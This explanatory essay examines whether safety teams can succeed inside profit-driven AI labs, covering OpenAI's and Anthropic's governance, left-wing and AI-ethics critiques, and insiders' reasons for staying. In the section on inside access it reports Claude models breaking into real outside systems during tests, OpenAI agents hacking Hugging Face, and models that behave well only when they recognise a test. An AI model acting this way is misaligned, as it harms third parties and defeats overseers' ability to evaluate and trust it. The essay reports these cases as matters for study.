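# Whether real safety work can happen inside profit-driven AI labs

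## Who controls the leading AI labs, and what is the dispute about?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ many of the people who study how to keep those systems from doing serious harm. Critics on the left and in AI ethics argue that commercial incentives keep these safety teams from succeeding, because ownership, funding and competition decide what a company does, whatever its staff intend. This argument is called the structural critique. Many safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI answer that they have to do safety work where the strongest models are.

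A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety work is research, testing and internal policy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of them. Capabilities research makes AI models more powerful. The two can be hard to separate. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

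OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, a conventional listed company. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him unfit to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account. But in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum holding, and not members of the public, can sue to enforce the duty to weigh the public purpose.

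### What would count as real safety work

People who argue over whether a lab's internal safety work is "real" often mean different things by the word, and a lab can do well by one standard and badly by another. Three tests distinguish these standards.

- Useful findings: do researchers inside the lab learn things that help to make AI systems safer? A lab can pass this test and then ignore its own results.
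- Changed decisions: does safety work alter what the company does when the change costs money, for instance by holding back a model that customers are waiting for? Safeguards that customers want anyway are weak evidence here, since a company that cared only about sales would build them too.
- Lower risk on balance: is the world safer than it would have been without the work, once any help to the AI race is counted? Safety staff may make a lab's products easier to sell or improve its standing with regulators, and so speed up the competition that worries them.

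Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit gets expensive. Whether a lab passes that test by changing its decisions depends a good deal on who has the power to make them. OpenAI has fought publicly over that power for three years.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the board crisis of 2023

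Sam Altman, Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, and according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are everybody.

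By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not cover the billions of dollars they estimated they needed for computing power and salaries. They created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, whose board kept legal control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In the company's operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to regard their money in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, without taking a seat on the board.

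On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered both men jobs running a new AI research group and said their colleagues could come too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

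The evidence that profit overrode safety in Altman's dismissal and return is weaker than the popularity of that account suggests. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Nor can anyone separate the employees' loyalty to Altman from their interest in the share sale. The crisis does show the limits of the board's control. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep him out once the staff and the main investor were able to rebuild the company elsewhere.

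### The restructuring dispute

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. News organizations reported at the time that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a for-profit company within two years. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, a week after OpenAI announced the round.

Under the plan OpenAI published that December, the capped-profit company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business by itself. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's board said the company needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares in a more conventional company.

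Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a rival company, xAI, was already suing. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. Emails from 2017 that OpenAI released during the litigation weakened his position, because they show that Musk himself discussed a for-profit OpenAI and sought majority control of it. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused his request to freeze the conversion but offered an early trial.

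Other objectors had no rival company to protect. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction. Its lawyers pointed out that a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to the mission, while the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no enforceable duty to the public. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear them too. They wrote that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit's control as essential to the mission and used it to recruit staff.

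Later that month, more than 30 people, including former OpenAI staff, law professors and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed "Not For Private Gain," an open letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They argued that the nonprofit existed to have control over a company that might build AGI, and that no sum of money could replace that control. They set aside the question of whether the nonprofit would get a fair price for it. They also listed what would be lost along with control: the cap on profits, the attorneys general's power to enforce the mission, and the nonprofit's claim to any AGI OpenAI built.

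OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in charge after all. The operating company would still become a public benefit corporation, and the cap on profits would still be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings heads that department and has reason to claim credit, but OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, gave much the same account, saying the board had decided after talks with both offices.

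### What the October 2025 settlement preserved

OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025, after Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object. Bonta's office had spent a year and a half on the case, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant for more shares if the company keeps growing. Microsoft got 27%, worth around $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, writes that these rights cover even AGI models. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

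The foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), not from its 26% stake. While the foundation holds the Class N shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member. Senior company staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

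These terms are stronger than those most public benefit corporations have, but they have gaps. OpenAI and the state did not define a "safety and security issue" in the memorandum, so the directors who approved a rushed release schedule would be the first to judge whether it counts as one. At least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board, but the rest may sit on both and would then be overseeing themselves. The foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. It must notify the attorney general 21 days before consenting to a change of control, which gives the state time to investigate or sue, but the memorandum does not give the state power to veto the change.

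Some critics thought the nonprofit's formal powers mattered little. Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The foundation's finances give that doubt some support. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued its stake in the company at about $130 billion. OpenAI said in the same announcement that the stake would fund the foundation's philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment, and would be worth more as the company succeeded. So the body that can stop a release for safety reasons also stands to lose money by doing so. The mission-only rule is supposed to neutralize that conflict, but whether it does will depend on directors' willingness to act against the value of the foundation's endowment.

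Musk's suit ended in May 2026 without settling whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), as well as Altman's removal and a reversal of the conversion. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

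With the suit no longer an obstacle, OpenAI took its first formal step toward a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. It has since slowed down. Altman called September an ill-advised time to go public, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). By December the company was seeking up to $20 billion more from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less keen than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's interests at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its giving that year at about $41 million. Most of that wealth is OpenAI stock, and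 the foundation had held it in this form for only two months, so the small sum is not yet strong evidence against the foundation.

OpenAI's listing could reopen its settlement with the attorneys general. A critic of the company's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for looser terms if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

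Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It has been a for-profit company from the start and is organized as a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and help choose its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the trust's original design a "modest experiment." Under that design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and the required majority would grow over time.

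Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a company files before it first sells shares to the public, that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The board has seven directors, as Ortutay sets out. The trust elects three, and other shareholders elect another three in a vote where the seven co-founders hold 50.1% through a special share. The trust nominates the seventh director, who can break a tie, but that person can join or leave the board only with the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust's majority therefore depends on a seat that the founders can block. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust outright.

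Anthropic tells investors that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. On paper, OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule, since they may not consider shareholders' returns at all when deciding safety issues. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, however, Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when their company's share price rises.

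Anthropic also lists its views on safety among the risks to investors, warning of "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Securities law pushes companies to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Mowshowitz found the filing's overall tone more informative. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI faster.

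Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and investors valued it at more than $2 trillion for part of that day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Investors pressed OpenAI to convert by attaching conditions to their money. Backers of the October 2024 round could withdraw theirs. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank made $22.5 billion depend on OpenAI finishing the restructuring. Outside pressure kept the investors from getting all of the December 2024 plan, above all pressure from Jennings and Bonta, two state attorneys general with legal authority over charitable assets. They preserved the foundation's right to choose directors and halt releases, but not the cap on profits. They had that leverage only because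 OpenAI started as a charity, and no attorney general has the same leverage over Anthropic.

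## Why do left-wing and AI ethics critics think profit defeats safety teams?

The structural critique does not depend on anyone at an AI company being greedy or dishonest. The journalist Garrison Lovely set out a detailed left-wing version of it in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the cover story of the socialist magazine's AI issue. He recounts in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (2024) that he spent five months on the article and drew on conversations with three dozen people.

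These critics argue that labs need outside investors because frontier models cost so much. Investors expect returns, and a lab that delays a product for safety's sake may lose customers to a rival. In their view, managers therefore put most of their money, computing power and staff into products, and safety research does best where it also improves a product. Employees who own shares have a reason to accept these priorities.

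### From investors' money to employees' shares

Meredith Whittaker is a former Google employee who cofounded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Her paper *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few technology companies controlled, not from scientific breakthroughs. Lovely shows how the need for capital made AI labs dependent on large companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all started as independent organizations with a mission, but by early 2024 Google owned DeepMind, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon.

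Lovely quotes an anonymous developer at a leading lab who thought that the labs' leaders pursued profit mostly to raise funds, since they expect AI to make money unnecessary, but that their investors then press them for profit in earnest. This is one person's opinion, though OpenAI's history fits it. Altman said in 2021 that nobody should want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely with very powerful AI systems. Four years later, OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits.

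Lovely's best example of the effect of competition is Google's chatbot Bard. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red," accepted more risk and rushed Bard out over the objections of employees, who had called it "a pathological liar" in internal discussions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubted that intentions matter much under such intense competition. But he was advising Musk's xAI on safety at the time, so he presumably thought someone inside a competing company could still do some good.

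The evidence on where the money goes is weaker. Lovely contrasts more than $600 billion of corporate investment in AI between 2020 and 2022 with an estimated 400 full-time AI safety researchers in September 2022. This compares dollars with people across a whole industry and doesn't show any lab's actual budget. In the Current Affairs interview *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, he cites a more direct example, OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to a safety team that reportedly never got it.

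In the same interview, Lovely grants that some safety work pays for itself. Companies don't want their chatbots to make racist remarks, so they spend money to prevent it. But he thinks research proportionate to the gravest risks would take a huge share of a lab's computing power, engineers and scientists, and that no company has a commercial reason to give up so much. The commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback fits his account.

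The claim that shares keep employees silent is the weakest step in the critics' argument. Lovely cites a New York Times report that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and those of their staff, and they stayed. OpenAI's employees had a share sale at stake when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. No one can tell how much the money mattered in either case. Shares can also have the opposite effect, because an employee who has sold enough of them can afford to quit.

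Lovely has since widened his argument in his book *Obsolete*, published in September 2026. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the book treats the replacement of human workers as a problem of political economy. Lovely writes there that a tiny group of people with enormous resources is trying to make everyone else obsolete. In an essay for TIME, excerpted in Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* (2026), he calls this pursuit "democratically illegitimate" and wants it to stop unless the public strongly supports it and scientists agree that it is safe. A lab's safety team could help meet the scientific condition, but it could not supply the public's consent, however good its research was.

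### Ethics staff at Google and other companies

AI ethics researchers reached similar conclusions earlier, some while working at AI companies. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Her managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

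Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* (2020) printed both sides' accounts. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, wrote that reviewers had only one day with the paper instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had resigned, because she had told Google she would leave unless it met several conditions, including identifying everyone consulted in the review. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. At first, Google's only explanation was a confidential document that her manager could read aloud to her.

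These accounts show that Google executives could block their own ethics staff from publishing on a technology central to the company, without saying who had objected. They do not establish that Google was protecting its business, and Gebru herself doubted that the paper was the whole reason for her departure. The paper came out anyway and became one of the best known in machine learning.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that it was hard to imagine anyone doing "any real research within these corporations." She worried that ethics researchers would become, in her co-lead's words, a "fig leaf" for problems that executives had no intention of fixing. She did not want companies to stop employing such researchers, but she wanted legal protection for them, outside oversight of their employers, and more funding for research that came from neither corporations nor the military.

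Whittaker argues that leaving for a university may not solve the problem, because academics who study modern AI depend on the same companies for data and computing power. She compares the industry's influence to that of the US military, which shaped what academics studied during the Cold War and punished those who dissented. She relies on this historical parallel and does not measure how far companies steer academic work. If she is right, working inside a lab differs less from working outside one than many critics suppose.

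Gebru was one prominent employee of one company. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked for wider patterns in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

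Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing to help but lacked authority themselves. Product managers controlled the schedule, and ethics staff often saw a product only when its launch was close and changes would delay it. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics staff had to justify their advice in the same terms. One intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone do so. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months. Those who objected loudly felt they were risking their careers, and people from marginalized groups often felt this most.

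Some of them did succeed. They got further when they joined a project early or presented an ethical problem as a flaw in the product. One interviewee said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make something better. A few worked at companies that had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses.

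These findings support the claim that companies put launches and revenue targets ahead of ethics work. They are less informative about the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, which study different risks at companies that present safety as part of their purpose. Many people declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample may lean toward people who had a grievance or felt secure enough to talk. One of the four authors worked at Google Research, so by 2023 a Google employee could at least co-author research critical of the industry.

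### Does profit shape what companies study?

Strauss, Moure and colleagues tested part of the argument with numbers in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories. They then searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words linked to risks from products already in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, and persuasion. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

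Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these risks, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies concentrated on testing models and aligning them with human intentions before release. The gap was widest for misinformation, on which the universities published 53 papers and the companies 8, although the universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall. The pattern reversed for accuracy, which covers problems such as made-up facts and coding errors. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy and the universities 28, so it made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. This is roughly what the structural critique predicts, since customers notice wrong answers and will pay for models that give fewer of them.

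However, the overall difference is small, and profit cannot explain why universities also neglect these risks. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics rarely get data on how people use AI products. They also attribute the companies' priorities partly to what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and their data cannot separate its influence from that of profit. The companies also did not neglect safety as a whole, which accounted for 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities'.

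Counting papers also leaves out work that companies never publish, including much of their monitoring of products in use. The researchers excluded system cards, which describe a lab's test results for a new model, and some of these cover risks such as persuasion. A count of papers also doesn't show whether anyone at the company acted on the research.

### Which risks the critics care about

Lovely takes the possibility of human extinction seriously and criticizes the left for ignoring it. Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, told him that talk of existential risk was "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action in the present. Lovely doubts that the industry is promoting the idea on purpose. He notes that only one of the nearly 700 people who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk ran a publicly traded company. He finds it more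 plausible that companies would rather be blamed for distant and abstract harms than for current ones, as the AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji suggested to him.

Gebru, whom Lovely describes as "no fan of the AI safety community," focused her disputed paper on social bias, environmental damage and models that string words together without reference to meaning. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google when it forced Gebru out, did not sign the staff letter supporting her. He later explained that he considered her concerns less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines taking over.

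The critics would therefore judge the same safety team differently. If a lab gave hundreds of researchers all the computing power they wanted to study how people might lose control of AI, Lovely would have to count that as progress, but Myers West could see it as more of the distraction she objects to. Evidence that a lab's safety work is well funded can answer Lovely's complaint without addressing Myers West's.

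### How well the argument holds up

A safety team under these pressures can still achieve something. Ali and colleagues found cases where ethics staff did change products. Critics can reply that such successes depend on persuasive individuals and friendly managers, and may disappear at the next reorganization. A senior employee at an AI company told Lovely that voluntary safety commitments would work well enough until labs came very close to human-level AI, and would then collapse because the incentive to be first was so strong. If so, a lab's good behavior so far is weak evidence against the critique. But critics who argue this need to say what evidence would change their minds, and the obvious evidence to examine is decisions that cost a lab a lot of money.

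People also race for reasons other than profit, which is a harder problem for the critics. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Helen Toner, one of its directors, later wrote in a co-authored paper that the release had apparently set off "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere. Critics can answer that OpenAI had already taken Microsoft's money by then. Governments compete too, and Lovely concedes that the deeper cause is competition in general, which he thinks is more frightening between countries than between companies. This concession weakens the case against profit in particular, because removing a lab's investors would not remove the pressure if its government still wanted to beat China.

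Safety can also help a company sell its products, since businesses want reliable AI. But critics argue that customers pay for their own safety, not everyone else's. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but has little reason to pay extra to make a pandemic or a loss of human control less likely. Lovely calls this externalizing risk, meaning that the company keeps the profit while the public bears the danger.

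Laws can change what is profitable, and the critics mostly agree with the objection on this point. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed expected regulation to make executives take their work seriously, particularly if it came with fines, although some feared clumsy rules. Gebru and Lovely both want protection for whistleblowers. Myers West points out that facial recognition looked inevitable in 2018 and that many places have since banned it. Lovely worries that companies will use their money to stop such laws, although Microsoft failed when it lobbied to keep models like ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act.

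The security expert Bruce Schneier divides AI's problems differently in Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026). He counts a model's confusion of facts, or its vulnerability to simple tricks, as technological problems, and says developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made progress on them because they prioritized them. He treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether publishers lose their income as questions about incentives under capitalism. The same AI assistant, for example, could give a doctor more time with each patient or let a clinic's managers fire four doctors and give their patients to the fifth.

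Schneier thinks other systems can produce AI with other priorities. He cites China's cheaper and more open models, and Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower. Apertus shows that public institutions can build a useful model, but not that they could keep up with the frontier labs. Schneier would not see falling behind as a failure, since he thinks the labs' constant pursuit of larger models is a business decision, not something the technology requires. Unlike Lovely, he does not want to slow AI down. He would rather tax its profits, enforce antitrust law and make companies pay for the energy they use.

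His distinction suggests leaving technological problems to safety teams and incentives to voters and governments. But the two are hard to separate in one of his own examples. He lists models' tendency to flatter users among the technological problems, then says it persists because developers choose to train models that please people. A safety researcher may know how to reduce the flattery but still need approval from a manager whose targets depend on users coming back.

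## Why do safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI choose to work inside?

A theory of change is a person's account of how they expect their work to lead to a better outcome. For a safety researcher at a frontier lab, it is usually something like this: she finds out how a model misbehaves, her employer changes how it trains or releases the model, other companies or lawmakers copy the change, and AI becomes less dangerous. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The insiders who have explained their choice in most detail accept much of the structural critique, including the claim that competition makes labs take too much risk, but they disagree with the critics about what a worried person should do about it.

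### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the founding statement of the insiders' case. It argues that safety researchers make fast progress only when they can experiment on the systems that worry them, and that small models are a poor substitute for large ones. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles partly from an AI's feedback. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need one to prove it.

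Anthropic admitted that safety research could speed up AI development. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. The company also generally did not publish its capabilities research. But it thought that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

Anthropic's investigation of its own models in 2026 is a good example of work that needed inside access. Between July 30 and September 9, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*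 (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. An outsider might have noticed the break-ins, but investigators need detailed records of what a model saw and did to tell recklessness from deception, and outsiders rarely get those records.

Anthropic was also judging its own product. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly by luck. In OpenAI's incident, hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, the independent evaluator Benton was about to join, investigated it. So outsiders can investigate incidents if a lab lets them in, but they still need someone inside to help.

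At OpenAI that person was Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the investigation. OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. A week later the three defended inside work in a letter to the company's safety overseers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* said that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and called researchers inside the company "a frontline defense." Korbak had also investigated why the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, had become a less reliable guide to the behavior of OpenAI's newest models. Finding the cause probably requires knowing how the company trained them. The three researchers had little reason to flatter a company that had just fired them, so their continued belief in inside work is some evidence of its value, although they were also defending their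 own records.

OpenAI advertises this kind of access to applicants. Its job posting *Researcher, Alignment, CoT Monitorability* says the company uses its researchers' monitoring systems on its largest reinforcement learning runs and corrects the training when the systems detect misbehavior.

Another OpenAI researcher, who has worked there for almost five years, doubts that access will stay useful. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, and so will behave well in tests regardless of how they would behave when nobody could stop them. Future experiments would then reveal almost nothing new about that second case, which matters most. The researcher also fears that models may already be close to giving biased advice on how to align their successors, which would undermine the common hope that better models will solve the problem.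 Better methods of looking inside models could prove this prediction wrong. If it is right, the main reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for working at the frontier gets weaker as models improve.

A lab also controls what its researchers may study and tell other people. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organizations. They deny leaking to the press and say their dealings with outsiders were within the scope of their jobs, though this is only their account. Still, their letter shows how much a safety researcher's usefulness can depend on rules that the employer can change. Anthropic did publish an embarrassing account of its models' break-ins, but the public has no way to know what a lab has found and not disclosed.

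### Shaping the model itself

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in November 2025. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes Claude's character and how it should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives two main reasons for the move. He thought that deciding what values a possibly superhuman AI should have was an unprecedented problem that suited his background. After years of writing about how labs build frontier models, he also wanted to see it up close.

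Carlsmith himself raises a serious objection to working on the instructions given to AI systems. The systems most likely to cause a catastrophe are those that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help with them. A rule against taking over the world is easy to write, but it is much harder to build an AI that reliably follows it. He gives the objection some weight but still considers the work worth trying.

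He thinks there is a 10% or greater chance that the technology his employer, Anthropic, is building destroys humanity's future. He also thinks that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let Anthropic do what it is doing, but he joined because the actual world is not like that. His best guess, though he is less sure of it than he would like, is that Anthropic does more good than harm, because a frontier lab can do things that others cannot, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He also thinks a person can do good inside a harmful organization, so his decision does not depend entirely on that guess.

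In a footnote, Carlsmith warns against relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would seriously hurt the company commercially. Critics such as Garrison Lovely say much the same about labs in general. Carlsmith's own theory of change can still work if they are right, because describing Claude's character better does Anthropic little commercial harm. But a plan that depends on Anthropic dropping out of the AI race would fail, and Carlsmith thinks a time may come when the company should drop out.

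He also said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would also leave if he came to see the move as a mistake, though he thought it more likely that he would find something more useful to do elsewhere.

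Readers of the post asked why Carlsmith was accepting shares in Anthropic, since a person who helps decide how Claude should behave might lose a fortune by recommending caution. He replied that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family, and would give them up if he later decided he should. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the shares hardly affected their judgment, and that friendships at work, a prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge were probably stronger biases. A reader pointed out that people often fail to notice what influences them.

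Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares. According to one employee in the same discussion, it matches relatively early staff three to one on up to half of their shares, and later staff one to one on up to a quarter. That may ease the worry about greed, but someone who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want the price to rise.

### Setting standards for rivals and lawmakers

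Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded and once ran Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a large financial stake in the company. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded that July, he said that a competitive lab can reduce risk in ways that no one else can. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, such as classifiers that block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It can try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory. If talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, its rivals will have to become more responsible to compete for them. It can also tell the world what the strongest models can do.

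Karnofsky compares this with a campaign for farm animals that Open Philanthropy funded. Activists had spent years trying to persuade people to go vegan and hoping for a ban on factory farming. They made much faster progress when they asked grocers and fast food companies to buy only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters could be enough to get a pledge, and Karnofsky estimates that companies kept about half of their pledges, maybe more.

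The comparison supports working inside less than it first appears to. The campaigners who won those pledges worked outside the companies and embarrassed them in public. As Karnofsky himself says, the campaign also worked only because cage-free eggs were cheap. He is comfortable with making the situation better without making it good, and he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level unless governments play an important role. His argument therefore supports measures that require little sacrifice from a lab, but gives less reason to think a lab would accept one that required a large sacrifice.

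Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position with more formal power when he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 15% risk that people will permanently lose control of AI within three years, and he does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he believes OpenAI could substantially reduce the risk if it acted well. He asks the public to judge the company by behavior that outsiders can verify, which is also a fair way to judge his decision to join.

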